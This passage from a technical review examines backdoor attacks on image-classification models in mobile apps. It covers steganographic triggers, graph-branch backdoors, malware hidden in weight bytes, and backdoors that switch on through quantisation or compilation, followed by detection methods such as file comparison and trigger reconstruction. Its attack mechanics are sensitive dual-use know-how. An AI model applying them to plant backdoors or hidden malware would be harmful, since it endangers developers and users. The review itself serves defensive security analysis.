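Wei and colleagues object that DeepPayload's extra branch is easy to see. BARWM changes only the weights, so it adds no branch. To get a model they could train again, Wei and colleagues read the type and settings of every layer from the model file, built the same network in Keras and copied the weights across. They then gave both versions the same images to confirm that the outputs matched.

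The researchers did not have the original training images, so they collected new ones to match the model's labels. They hid a text string in some of the new images and relabelled those images with the target class. They then retrained the network on the altered and unaltered images together and converted it back to the format the app uses.

Steganography means hiding a message inside a picture. BARWM does this with StegaStamp, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder takes a picture and a string and returns the picture with faint changes, and the decoder is trained to recover the string. Training penalises the encoder for changes a person could see and the decoder for getting the message wrong. The backdoor needs only the encoder, because the classifier can learn that pictures with the encoder's traces belong to the target class without decoding the string.

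If *x* is the clean picture, the triggered one is

$$x'=x+G(x)$$

where *G* is the change that the encoder calculates. It depends on the picture, so every picture gets a different pattern, which makes this a sample-specific trigger. Many defences look for one pattern that all triggered images share, and Wei and colleagues argue that those defences would find nothing here.

The paper describes the encoder and the string together as the attacker's secret key. None of its three experiments tests whether a different string with the same encoder also triggers the backdoor. If it does, the string adds no secrecy, and anyone with a similar encoder might be able to use the backdoor.

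### BARWM's results on 11 app models

Wei and colleagues searched 38,387 Android apps and found 89 models in 66 of them. Forty of the models classified images. The researchers attacked the 11 whose purpose and labels they could identify, including models for traffic signs, banknotes, retinal disease and pneumonia. They compared BARWM with DeepPayload, a BadNets white square and a fixed pattern of faint noise.

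| Attack | Mean benign accuracy | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.22% | – |
| White square (BadNets) | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| Faint noise | 90.98% | 95.64% |
| DeepPayload | 87.90% | 83.88% |
| BARWM | 91.15% | 96.38% |

BARWM outperforms the white-square trigger by only about one percentage point, and the white square did better on 4 of the 11 models. Most of the attack's strength therefore comes from the attacker's ability to retrain the model, which makes even the white square, the oldest trigger, effective. BARWM's hidden string mainly makes the triggered picture less conspicuous.

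The average benign accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of individual models did. The pneumonia model fell from 90.06% to 85.26%, a loss that a routine accuracy test might well reveal, while the traffic-sign model rose from 96.64% to 99.63%. That gain probably came from the ordinary pictures in the retraining set, as Wei and colleagues suggest, rather than from the backdoor. Retraining a clean copy on the same ordinary pictures would have separated the two effects, but they report no such control.

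Accuracy fell further in a test on 50,000 ImageNet images, from 68.07% to 61.27% for MobileNetV2 and from 71.18% to 62.37% for NASNetMobile. Both networks lost even more accuracy with the white square, which suggests that much of the loss came from the retraining. A developer who knows the expected accuracy would notice a drop of seven to nine points.

All these figures come from models tested outside their apps. Wei and colleagues do not report how many apps kept working with the replaced file, so their success rate cannot be compared with DeepPayload's 54 of 116.

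### Whether BARWM really beats DeepPayload

The 12.50-point gap in success rate between the two attacks depends on the choice of DeepPayload trigger. Wei and colleagues used the handwritten T, the weakest of the three triggers in the original study. They built their own detector for it, which was 83.46% accurate. In the original study, the alert icon had a recall of 89.3% on photographs from real cameras.

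The loss of accuracy is stranger, as the results in the table show. Each team added a DeepPayload branch to the same four networks. The false-alarm share is calculated from the equation above.

| Network | Accuracy in Li and colleagues | Accuracy in Wei and colleagues | Implied false alarms in Wei and colleagues | Attack success in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 65.3% → 64.2% | 68.07% → 62.33% | 8.4% | 68.41% |
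| NASNetMobile | 71.3% → 69.9% | 71.18% → 63.38% | 11.0% | 68.42% |
| ResNet50 | 68.9% → 68.0% | 68.08% → 31.36% | 53.9% | 87.50% |
| VGG16 | 63.7% → 62.8% | 64.28% → 29.24% | 54.5% | 87.50% |

ResNet50 lost 0.9 points in one study and 36.72 in the other. Wei and colleagues suggest that deeper and more complex networks are more sensitive, and that the branch may disrupt how they extract features. But the branch only reads the input and swaps the output, so it can't disrupt the layers in between. VGG16 also isn't especially deep, with 13 convolutional layers (which detect visual patterns) compared with 52 in MobileNetV2 and 356 in NASNetMobile.

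Only false alarms can explain these figures, and the detector must raise them on more than half of all clean images. The high success rate for ResNet50 and VGG16 therefore means little, since many of the triggered images would set off the detector even without the trigger.

The four success rates also fall into two pairs, 87.50% twice and 68.4% twice. In this design, success depends almost entirely on the detector rather than the network beside it. The same detector run on the same images should give nearly the same rate all four times, so the detector seems to have received the images in two different forms.

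The standard pre-processing divides these networks in the same way. Keras scales pixel values to between −1 and 1 for MobileNetV2, and TensorFlow's *preprocess input* gives the same range for NASNetMobile. For ResNet50, TensorFlow's *preprocess input* describes a function that reorders the colours to blue, green, red and subtracts ImageNet's average from each, without scaling. Keras' *VGG preprocessing utilities* give the same treatment for VGG16. The values then run from about −124 to 151.

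A detector trained on values between −1 and 1 would therefore receive values more than a hundred times too large from ResNet50's input, with red and blue swapped. It could easily raise an alarm on half of all images. In this case, wrong normalisation would have spoiled the attack. The reference-tensor test checks for the same fault in an app.

This explanation is a hypothesis, since neither paper states how the researchers normalised the detector's input. Li and colleagues also took their networks from Keras and lost only 0.9 points on both ResNet50 and VGG16, so they must have avoided the mismatch, although the design they describe only resizes the detector's input. Running the detector alone on clean images, prepared one way and then the other, would show whether the explanation is right.

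A mismatch probably matters less for the 11 app models, because most of the 89 models that Wei and colleagues extracted derive from MobileNet. Those 11 lost an average of 3.32 points under DeepPayload. For them, the choice of trigger is a stronger objection than the mismatch. Wei and colleagues found no working code for attacking TFLite files with DeepPayload, so they converted each file to TensorFlow's format and back, which they say did no harm.

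These results compare BARWM with a weak version of DeepPayload, though BARWM may still be the stronger attack. A reviewer has to plan for both, since a check of the model's graph would reveal the branch that DeepPayload adds but not the weights that BARWM retrains.

### How invisible the hidden string is

Wei and colleagues call BARWM's triggers imperceptible. Their evidence is a figure with four example pictures and two similarity scores. One is PSNR, which averaged 26.40 decibels on ImageNet and 27.39 on a set of traffic signs. It converts directly into a typical pixel change:

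$$\text{change}=\frac{255}{10^{\,\mathrm{PSNR}/20}}$$

A PSNR of 26.40 means a typical change of about 12 brightness levels out of 255, and 27.39 means about 11. Changes this large can be invisible in grass or fabric but may show up as blotches in a clear sky or on a plain wall. PSNR averages over the whole picture, so a visible change and an invisible one can have the same PSNR.

The other score, MS-SSIM, compares structure at several scales, and 1 means that two pictures are identical. On ImageNet, BARWM scored 0.932 and the white square, which anyone can see, scored 0.902. Because these scores are so close, MS-SSIM is weak support for the claim that BARWM's trigger is invisible. Wei and colleagues did not ask any viewers to tell clean pictures from triggered ones, which would have tested the claim directly. The numbers do support the conclusion that BARWM's trigger is fainter than the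 other three.

They also did not test the trigger through a camera. StegaStamp's designers built it to survive printing and photography, so a printed picture with a hidden string might still activate the backdoor. That wouldn't help much in the weapons-camera example that Wei and colleagues use, because the encoder needs a finished picture to calculate the change, and nobody can calculate it in advance for a live scene with people moving through it. An attacker could hold up a print of an encoded photograph, but a person watching the camera feed would see the print.

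BARWM suits attackers who supply image files or control the model's input on their own phone. DeepPayload's alert icon is far easier to see than BARWM's trigger, but it worked in a test with real cameras.

Wei and colleagues did not run any backdoor detector on their models. They argue that their attack defeats existing defences because the trigger differs for each image. This is plausible for defences that search for a shared pattern, but other defences work differently, and the argument remains untested.

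### MalModel: malware inside the weights

Hua and colleagues' MalModel uses a DeepPayload-style branch, but its trigger starts malware hidden in the model's weights instead of changing the prediction.

A weight usually takes up four bytes, and the later bytes barely affect its value. If the first two bytes of a weight near 0.0357 stay the same, the other two can hold anything and the weight still lies between 0.03564 and 0.03589. A network with millions of weights therefore has room for megabytes of other data. Hua and colleagues put 2.09 megabytes of malware into SqueezeNet, a 4.73-megabyte network, and its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 54.85%. With 3.16 megabytes of malware, however, its accuracy fell to 0.95%.

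The triggers were reflections, motion blur and eyeglasses. These appear in ordinary photographs, so the attacker can wait for the victim to take a blurred picture. The detectors found between 89% and almost 100% of triggered test images, with a precision of about 95% or higher.

The maximum delay of 39 milliseconds given in the abstract covers only the prediction. Loading the model also takes longer, because the app extracts the malware at that point. MobileNetV2 normally loaded in 151 milliseconds, but took between 378 and 2,125 milliseconds with malware inside. Hua and colleagues suggest extracting the malware in the background, which would make the delay harder to notice.

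They uploaded the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 60 antivirus engines. Between 22 and 38 engines recognised each piece of malware in its original form, but none did once it was in the model's weights. DeepPayload's altered apps also passed VirusTotal. Antivirus engines mostly look for known patterns in code, so a clean scan is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

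MalModel altered 24 of 58 apps (41%). The failures included 18 models with several inputs or outputs and 7 that were encrypted or in a custom format. Hua and colleagues began with 43,507 apps, the same number as in the DeepPayload study, and the two teams share members. The samples may overlap heavily, so the 41% should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier 46.6%. The 41% figure is unchanged in the journal version, published in October 2025.

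The altered model cannot extract or run the malware by itself. The app must contain extra code to do this, so the attacker must also be able to change the app. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers should destroy the malware, because it leaves no spare bytes.

### Backdoors made from the graph alone

DeepPayload's detector recognizes the trigger using trained weights, so resetting all the weights and retraining the network would remove the backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes backdoors that survive this. The added operations respond to a trigger without any trained weights and link the input directly to the output. Training changes the weights but not the operations, so the backdoor remains.

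*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which researchers reset a network's weights and retrained it on clean ImageNet pictures. An architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of images containing the trigger, while a BadNets backdoor worked on fewer than 2%. This is expected because resetting the weights erases everything the network learned from BadNets.

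Developers usually fine-tune a model they have taken from elsewhere, training it a little further on their own pictures, rather than resetting it. DeepPayload's branch might survive that too. Training adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the error, and a tiny change in the detector almost never flips *m* between 0 and 1. Training would therefore leave the detector largely unchanged. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they assumed the developer had already released the model.

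*A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a later graph backdoor called ShadowLogic. DeepPayload had edited graphs in much the same way three years earlier, though HiddenLayer presents its method as new. The main difference is that some ShadowLogic triggers are simple rules that need no detector.

In its first demonstration, HiddenLayer modified a ResNet classifier by adding operations that detect a pure red pixel. The modified model labeled all 11 test pictures with a red square as "tench", a kind of fish, and gave the same pictures their usual labels without the square. Eleven pictures show that the mechanism works but are too few to estimate a success rate or a false-alarm rate.

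In ordinary pixel values, the rule requires red of at least 250, green of at most 2 and blue of exactly 0, which a camera or JPEG compression could easily miss. The rule also assumes ImageNet normalisation. In an app that scales pixels to between −1 and 1, green can never fall below the limit of −2, so the backdoor would never work. An attacker who edits a graph therefore has to know how the app prepares its images.

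HiddenLayer also built triggers that depend on what the model recognises. One version of the ResNet model changes every "German shepherd" label to "Pomeranian". Another backdoor, in the object detector YOLO, hides a person whenever the model detects a person and a cup in the same scene. This design is more worrying for a camera app because it works on an ordinary live scene and doesn't depend on exact pixel values. HiddenLayer shows it in a video but gives no measurements.

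HiddenLayer made these models in ONNX, a format for moving networks between frameworks, and says the method works in any format that stores a graph, including TensorFlow and Core ML. It also says the backdoor survives fine-tuning and, in a later claim, conversion between formats. Both claims make sense if the backdoor's operations contain no trained weights and the developer keeps the whole graph. But many developers replace a pre-trained network's last layer with their own, which should remove a branch that acts only on the final scores, though one that feeds into an earlier layer would stay.

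## Backdoors that appear when a model is compressed

A model supplier can publish a network in which a trigger has no effect until an app developer converts the network for phones. Conversion usually includes quantisation, which stores each weight as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit floating-point number and so changes almost every weight slightly. An attacker who can predict these changes can train the network so that they activate a backdoor. A developer who tests only the downloaded network can therefore miss the backdoor in the converted version that users run.

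A backdoor that appears when a model is compressed threatens developers who convert the model themselves. An attacker who repackages an app or supplies a finished .tflite file can use an ordinary backdoor instead.

### How rounding changes a decision

For each number *r* in the original network, the converter stores the integer

$$q=\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{r}{s}\right)+z$$

Here *s* is the scale, the size of one step between neighbouring integers, and *z* is the integer that represents zero. When the phone runs the model, it in effect uses *s*(*q* − *z*) in place of *r*. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (Tian, Suya and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple scheme in which *z* is 0 and *s* is the range of the weights divided by 256. If the weights in a layer span 2.56, one step is 0.01, and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.005.

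Suppose a network has an internal value that is 30 when the trigger is in the picture and 3 when it isn't. The network multiplies this value by a weight of 0.0154 and gives the attacker's answer if the product is more than 0.5. With the trigger, the product is 0.462, so the network answers correctly. The converter divides the weight by 0.01, rounds the result from 1.54 to 2, and stores the 2, which the phone uses as a weight of 0.02. The product with the trigger is now 0.60, so the network gives the attacker's answer. Without the trigger, the product is about 0.05 before conversion and 0.06 after, so neither version gives the attacker's answer on ordinary pictures. In a real network, the effect comes from small changes to many weights.

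The converter also needs a scale for the activations, the values that pass between layers. Activations depend on the picture, so the developer supplies sample pictures, called calibration data, and the converter uses them to estimate the activations' range.

### Training a backdoor in, then out again

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, attacked the standard TFLite converter. They first tried to train a clean full-precision model and a backdoored 8-bit version at the same time, but the two aims conflicted and the results fluctuated badly. They then split the work into two stages:

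1. They trained an ordinary backdoor into the full-precision model by poisoning 1% of the training data. An 8-bit version of this model has the backdoor too.
2. They continued training on triggered pictures with the correct labels, so that the full-precision model unlearned the backdoor. They kept the scale fixed and stopped each weight from moving more than half a step.

The second stage works because many different weights round to the same integer. With a step of 0.01, every weight between 0.015 and 0.025 becomes 2.

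| | Weight | Full-precision product with trigger | Stored integer | Product with trigger on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 0.0200 | 0.60 (backdoor active) | 2 | 0.60 (backdoor active) |
| After stage two | 0.0154 | 0.462 (inactive) | 2 | 0.60 (backdoor active) |

The half-step limit guarantees that the integer stays the same only if the weight starts on a whole step. For other weights, the researchers added a penalty for any change in the stored integers.

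The tests covered three networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50) on three collections of small pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The trigger was a 6-by-6-pixel square in one corner. The ranges below cover the three networks.

| Pictures | Attack success at full precision, after stage one | At full precision, after stage two | After TFLite conversion to 8 bits |
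|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0.22–1.04% | 99.26–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.78–99.88% | 0.50–0.81% | 99.35–99.78% |
| GTSRB | 99.78–99.88% | 0.25–0.41% | 98.79–99.84% |

The middle column is so low that the researchers must have left pictures of the target class out of the count.

Measuring a model's accuracy gives almost no warning of the backdoor. Conversion changed the accuracy of clean models by at most 0.06 percentage points and that of attacked models by at most 0.46, sometimes upwards. The evidence is limited because the pictures were no more than 32 pixels a side and the trigger was pasted in digitally. The experiments don't show how well such a trigger would work when photographed with a phone.

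### Hiding a backdoor from pruning as well

Pruning also shrinks a model, by removing the weights, or whole groups of weights, that seem to matter least. Tian and colleagues built backdoors that appear after pruning and others that appear after quantisation. At every training step, they made a compressed copy of the model and adjusted the weights so that the copy gave the attacker's answer to pictures with the trigger while the original gave the correct one. Ma and colleagues had found this simultaneous training unstable.

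The researchers used PyTorch's converter for phone processors and trained each model five times, with a different target class each time. The table gives the average attack success rate and its standard deviation, in per cent.

| Pictures and network | 8-bit, calibrated with training pictures | 8-bit, calibrated with unrelated pictures | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 94.7 ± 9.3 | 89.5 ± 8.3 |
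| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.0 ± 37.2 | 68.7 ± 34.0 | 96.8 ± 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 96.1 ± 4.1 | 91.0 ± 8.9 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 88.1 ± 19.8 | 56.5 ± 37.3 | 92.8 ± 6.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 98.9 ± 1.2 | 99.4 ± 0.3 |
| GTSRB, MobileNetV2 | 73.9 ± 31.9 | 67.8 ± 32.6 | 99.2 ± 0.2 |

The attack is more dangerous than its large deviations suggest. An average of 80.0 with a deviation of 37.2 is consistent with four runs in which the attack almost always worked and one in which it failed. An attacker can convert each model privately, discard the failures and publish one that works.

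Automatic pruning tools often retrain the model as they remove weights, but the pruning experiments used versions that don't. Retraining might damage the backdoor, so the results may overstate the danger to a team that retrains while pruning. Pruning also lowered VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about four points. A developer would probably notice the drop but might blame it on the compression.

### What the attacker has to know

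The quantisation attacks need the rounding rule and a good prediction of the scale, and an attacker can get both by running the public converter. They depend much less on the calibration data, because the backdoor is in the weights and calibration only sets the range of the activations. Ma and colleagues calibrated one ResNet18 with CIFAR-10 pictures, similar pictures and traffic signs, and attack success stayed between 99.70% and 100% in all three cases. Calibration data had a larger effect in the results in the table above, but average attack success was still at least 56% even with unrelated pictures.

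Choosing another 8-bit mode in TFLite doesn't stop the attack either. With models prepared for the full-integer mode, the attack also succeeded at least 99.38% of the time in two other modes, one that stores activations as 16-bit integers and one that sets the activation range while the model runs. This is because all three modes round the weights in the same way.

An attacker who targets pruning needs to know roughly how much of the model the developer will remove. A backdoor made for 30% pruning often weakened quickly at other rates. Tian and colleagues therefore trained the backdoor for several rates between 30% and 50% at once. The attack succeeded more than 89% of the time across that range, except on one network at 30% pruning, where it succeeded 65% of the time.

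### Whether current converters are still exposed

Google's TFLite team confirmed to Ma and colleagues that adjusting TFLite would not stop the attack, because the weakness comes from the general design of quantisation after training. The experiments used TensorFlow 2.5, so they did not directly test today's LiteRT converter, but newer work finds the same weakness. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeats an older quantisation attack on the AlexNet network, and at 8 bits the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) also treats ordinary rounding to the nearest 8-bit or 4-bit integer as open to attack. Developers should assume that any converter with predictable rounding is exposed.

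The converter can also be malicious. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a tool that plants a backdoor by choosing whether to round weights up or down, guided by the developer's calibration pictures. The original model is clean, so testing it won't reveal the backdoor and repairing it won't prevent it. A team can reduce this risk by getting the converter from its official source and repeating the conversion with a fresh installation on a separate machine. The same version, settings and calibration data should produce the same weights.

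### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Compiling a model can change its outputs even if its weights stay at 32 bits. A compiler turns a network into fast code for a particular processor, partly by merging and reordering its calculations. Computers round after each step, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ from *a* + (*b* + *c*) in the last digits. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used these differences to activate a backdoor with official, unmodified compilers.

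Their attack acts on the first activation layer, which blocks values below a cut-off. They choose a trigger that makes some values entering this layer unusually large. They then set the cut-off so that, with the trigger present, a value falls just below it in the original model and just above it in the compiled one. They train the later layers to give the attacker's answer when the value gets through.

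The experiments covered six image models and three compilers, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance. Afterwards it worked 96.6–100% of the time, while the original and compiled models agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures. In one experiment, the backdoor targeted a single combination of compiler and processor. The trigger worked 99.79% of the time there and stayed at chance level in the five other combinations, so a test on the wrong processor would have missed the backdoor.

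The experiments did not include phones or TFLite. But phone apps can also run a model on different processors, which may do the arithmetic in different orders. The attack is therefore plausible on a phone but unproven.

Chen and colleagues also report finding "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had attacked. This is much weaker evidence of danger, because they searched for pictures on which a model's top two scores were almost equal, so that the tiniest difference would change the label. The patterns were also large. In one example, the researchers could replace only 25,373 pixels with random values, about half of a 224 by 224 picture, so the pattern took up the other half. Such a pattern exploits a near-tie, so it is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor.

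### Testing the file that ships

The practical response to all these attacks is to test the converted model on a phone, with the runtime the app uses. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) notes that the overwhelming majority of evaluations of backdoor defences use full-precision models, so a detector's good published results may not hold for an 8-bit version.

Desktop testing can also be too slow to be practical. Ma and colleagues needed about six seconds per picture to run an 8-bit TFLite model on a PC, or 83 hours for 50,000 pictures. They wrote an emulator to avoid this delay, but an emulator cannot replace the phone in a release test.

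To compare the two versions:

1. Take the model from the signed release build, or from the server if the app downloads it, and check that its hash matches the file approved for release.
2. Give both versions the same saved tensors, so that differences in pre-processing can't affect the result. If the converted model takes integers, convert the tensors with the input scale and zero point stored in its file.
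3. Run the converted model on every type of processor the app may use, including the fallback when a graphics chip is unavailable.
4. Record the label and all the scores for each picture, from both versions.
5. Repeat the comparison with possible triggers added, such as coloured squares, stickers and printed symbols in different positions.

Some disagreement is normal, and the amount depends on what the team compares.

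| Comparison | Result for clean models |
|---|---|
| 32-bit model before and after compilation (Chen and colleagues) | Same label for 99.94–100% of pictures |
| 32-bit and 8-bit versions (Ma and colleagues) | Accuracy within 0.06 points |

The second row gives accuracy, which can stay the same even when many labels change. If the 8-bit version corrects 20 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, at least 40 labels have changed but its accuracy has not. A team therefore needs its own baseline, which it can get by training a clean model of the same design, converting it with the same settings and counting how many labels change. It should do the count on the same phone, because Shin found that one 8-bit model can give different labels on different devices.

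Which labels change after conversion matters as much as how many. Rounding should mostly change labels where the original model's top two scores were close. Changes are more suspicious if the original model was highly confident in its answer, or if most of the new labels are the same. For example, if 40 of 1,000 labels change and 30 of the new ones are "telephone", the team should check those 30 pictures for a shared feature.

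Testing with ordinary pictures alone will not reveal these backdoors, because attackers train the full-precision and 8-bit versions to give the same answers on those pictures. The fifth step is therefore essential. When the trigger was the corner square used against TFLite, the full-precision model gave the attacker's answer about 1% of the time or less, and the 8-bit model about 99% of the time. This gap is easy to see, but only if the tester happens to try a similar trigger.

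### Changing the model before conversion

Small random changes to the weights can push some of them across a rounding boundary and disrupt the backdoor. Ma and colleagues added such noise to two full-precision models before conversion. At first, attack success fell while accuracy held. With more noise, attack success rose again because the noise undid the training that had hidden the backdoor. Still more noise reduced both attack success and accuracy. They recommend the method as an easy precaution, but a team that doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether it has added the right amount of noise.

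Yang and colleagues replace the random noise with a calculated change. They convert the model once, measure how far rounding moved each weight, and move the original weight in the opposite direction before converting it again:

$$W'=W-\alpha\,\big(Q(W)-W\big)$$

*W* is the original weight, *Q*(*W*) is its value after rounding, and α sets the size of the correction. In the earlier example, rounding moved 0.0154 up by 0.0046. With α at 0.25, the corrected weight is 0.01425, which rounds to 1 instead of 2. The product with the trigger is then 0.30, and the backdoor stays off.

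The correction changes the integer only for weights that were close to a rounding boundary. If weights are spread evenly between the integers and the scale stays the same, the share that changes is α/(1 + α), or 20% in this case. Many of these weights have nothing to do with the backdoor, so the team has to check accuracy again.

Yang and colleagues report that the method reduces attack success to near zero on several image networks at 8 and 4 bits. They also say it needs no examples of the trigger. But their procedure chooses the value of α with the lowest attack success among those that preserve accuracy, and a defender can't measure attack success without the trigger. The method also doesn't cover malicious converters or ordinary backdoors.

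Some evidence, mainly from the compiler attack, suggests that retraining the model on clean pictures before conversion weakens the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced attack success from 100% to 24.43% and 18.39% on two CIFAR-10 networks, where a clean model would score about 10%. Ma and colleagues expect retraining to remove their backdoor, but they did not test it.

Storing the weights as 16-bit decimals should defeat a backdoor designed for 8-bit rounding, because the weights change far less. In the example, 0.0154 would change by less than 0.00001 and the product would stay below 0.5. This is a prediction from the arithmetic. The file would be about twice the size of an 8-bit one, and 16-bit storage wouldn't stop the compiler attack, which also worked at 16 bits.

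Quantisation does not reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested this on models that read text in pictures. One backdoor still worked 96% of the time at 4 bits but stopped working at 8, so a test at one precision can't replace a test at another.

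## Testing a model for backdoors before release

A team that still has a trusted copy of its model can find almost any tampering within minutes by comparing the files. A team that got its model from someone else has nothing to compare it with and must search for an unknown trigger. That search can take days, and finding no trigger doesn't prove that the model is clean.

### Comparing with a trusted original

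The easiest comparison uses a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from every byte of a file. If the SHA-256 hash of the model in the app matches that of the approved file, the files are the same and the team can stop comparing. A match doesn't rule out a backdoor that the supplier put in the model before approval.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because converting the model again with a newer converter or correcting a label in its metadata also changes the hash. The team should then compare the two computation graphs operation by operation and the weights number by number. This comparison shows the extra branch that DeepPayload adds to the graph and the weights that BARWM changes by retraining.

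To see how a difference between the files affects the scores, the team runs both files on the same saved tensors and compares the results. With DeepPayload, the scores for clean pictures differ only when the trigger detector raises a false alarm. The accuracy figures from Li and colleagues imply that this happens on about 1.7% of clean pictures for MobileNetV2. At that rate, the team needs about 180 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed answer. With BARWM, the scores should differ on nearly every picture.

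A more careful attacker could train a detector that raises fewer false alarms. If the rate were one in 10,000, the team would need to test about 30,000 pictures for the same 95% chance of seeing one, but the graph comparison would still reveal the branch immediately.

### Why accuracy is a weak test

DeepPayload lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy from 65.3% to 64.2%. Suppose a team measures the original on one random set of pictures and the suspect model on another. The number of pictures it needs in each set is

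$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The answer is about 29,600 pictures in each set. Li and colleagues used 2,000. With two separate sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be 1.5 points, which is more than the fall itself.

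| Attack | Accuracy before and after | Pictures needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| BARWM on MobileNetV2 | 68.07% → 61.27% | About 770 |
| DeepPayload on MobileNetV2 | 65.3% → 64.2% | About 29,600 |
| BARWM, average of 11 app models | 91.22% → 91.15% | About 2.6 million |

An accuracy test can therefore catch a clumsy attack. But attackers can measure accuracy too, and release only a model that passes.

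### What clean pictures cannot show

Suppose two models give the same answer on every picture that doesn't contain a certain sticker, but one of them answers "telephone" whenever the sticker appears. If no test picture contains the sticker, both models get the same score, no matter how many pictures the test uses.

A long test normally does limit the risk. If a model makes no mistakes on *n* random pictures, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*, or 0.006% for 50,000 pictures. But this holds only for pictures chosen in the same way as the test set. The error rate in real use is

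$$E=(1-\pi)\,e+\pi s$$

where π is the share of pictures that contain the trigger, *e* is the error rate on clean pictures and *s* is the error rate on triggered ones. A clean test measures *e* and gives no information about *s*. The attacker controls π, and someone who wants to unlock one phone needs only one triggered picture.

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. A colour square of 6 by 6 pixels has 108 values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10²⁶⁰ patterns even at a single position in the image. Detection methods instead rely on assumptions about how backdoors usually behave, and an attacker can try to build a backdoor that violates them.

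### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-known method, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), measures how much of a picture has to change before the model gives a particular answer. In a clean model, one change that turns every picture into a "telephone" usually has to be large. In a backdoored model, it need be no larger than the trigger. For each class *c*, the method looks for the smallest change that works:

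$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(F((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,c\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}m_{ij}$$

Here *F* is the model and ℓ measures how far its answer is from *c*. The mask *m* has a value for each pixel, from 0 (keep it) to 1 (replace it), Δ holds the replacement colours, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The weight λ controls how strongly the search favours small masks. The method has four steps:

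1. Choose a class, and start with any mask and pattern.
2. Use the model's gradients, which show how small changes affect the error, to adjust both until more than 99% of clean pictures receive that class. Keep the mask as small as possible.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Flag any class whose mask is much smaller than the others.

The last step uses an anomaly index. If *s* is the size of a mask (the sum of its values), the index for class *c* is

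$$a_c=\frac{|s_c-\mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes of 16, 48, 55, 60, 63, 67, 70, 76, 81 and 90. The median is 65, and the median distance from it is 10.5. The smallest mask is 49 below the median, so its index is 49/(1.4826 × 10.5), or 3.1. The next smallest has an index of 1.1. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2, so they would flag only the class with the smallest mask.

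The method assumes that the team has clean, correctly labelled pictures and can get gradients from the model. It also assumes that one small, fixed trigger works on pictures of every class, and that most classes have no backdoor.

The method worked well under these conditions. All six backdoored models in the study, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces, had an index above 3, and the clean models stayed below 2. However, the study tested only five different clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged classes that had no backdoor, including 23 of the 1,283 people in a face model.

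The search took 14.6 seconds per class on a graphics card, or 5.2 hours for those 1,283 people. Stopping early on unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours. A full search of a larger face model could take up to 17 days.

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks that break their assumptions:

- **Large triggers:** In a traffic-sign model with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 no longer stood out.
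- **Many infected classes:** Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own trigger.
- **Several triggers for one class:** Each run found only one of nine triggers, but three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.
- **Triggers that work on only one class of picture:** The team has to test every pair of classes, which multiplies the work by the number of classes.

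Sample-specific triggers are harder to detect. Even if BARWM's triggers had a common pattern, it would probably be faint and cover the whole picture. Changing 50,176 pixels by about 12 brightness levels each requires a mask size of roughly 2,000 or more, compared with 576 for a solid 24-by-24 square. The mask might therefore be no smaller than those of clean classes.

The search fails for a different reason on a DeepPayload branch, because the branch's switch is either on or off and the gradients therefore provide no information about the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* also reports that trigger reconstruction has significant difficulty with triggers that involve several branches or parts.

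An 8-bit TFLite file provides no useful gradients either. A team can instead rebuild the model in trainable form, as Wei and colleagues did to attack apps, and search the copy for backdoors. The copy must contain the rounded weights from the file, in case a backdoor appears only after rounding. The team should also check that the copy and the original model give nearly the same scores on the same input tensors.

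Testers can also search for triggers by trial and error, using only the model's outputs. *DeBackdoor* (2025) generates possible triggers and improves them according to how often they make the model give the target answer. It perfectly separated clean models from those with blended triggers, which are patterns mixed faintly into the whole picture.

### Which methods do best in recent tests

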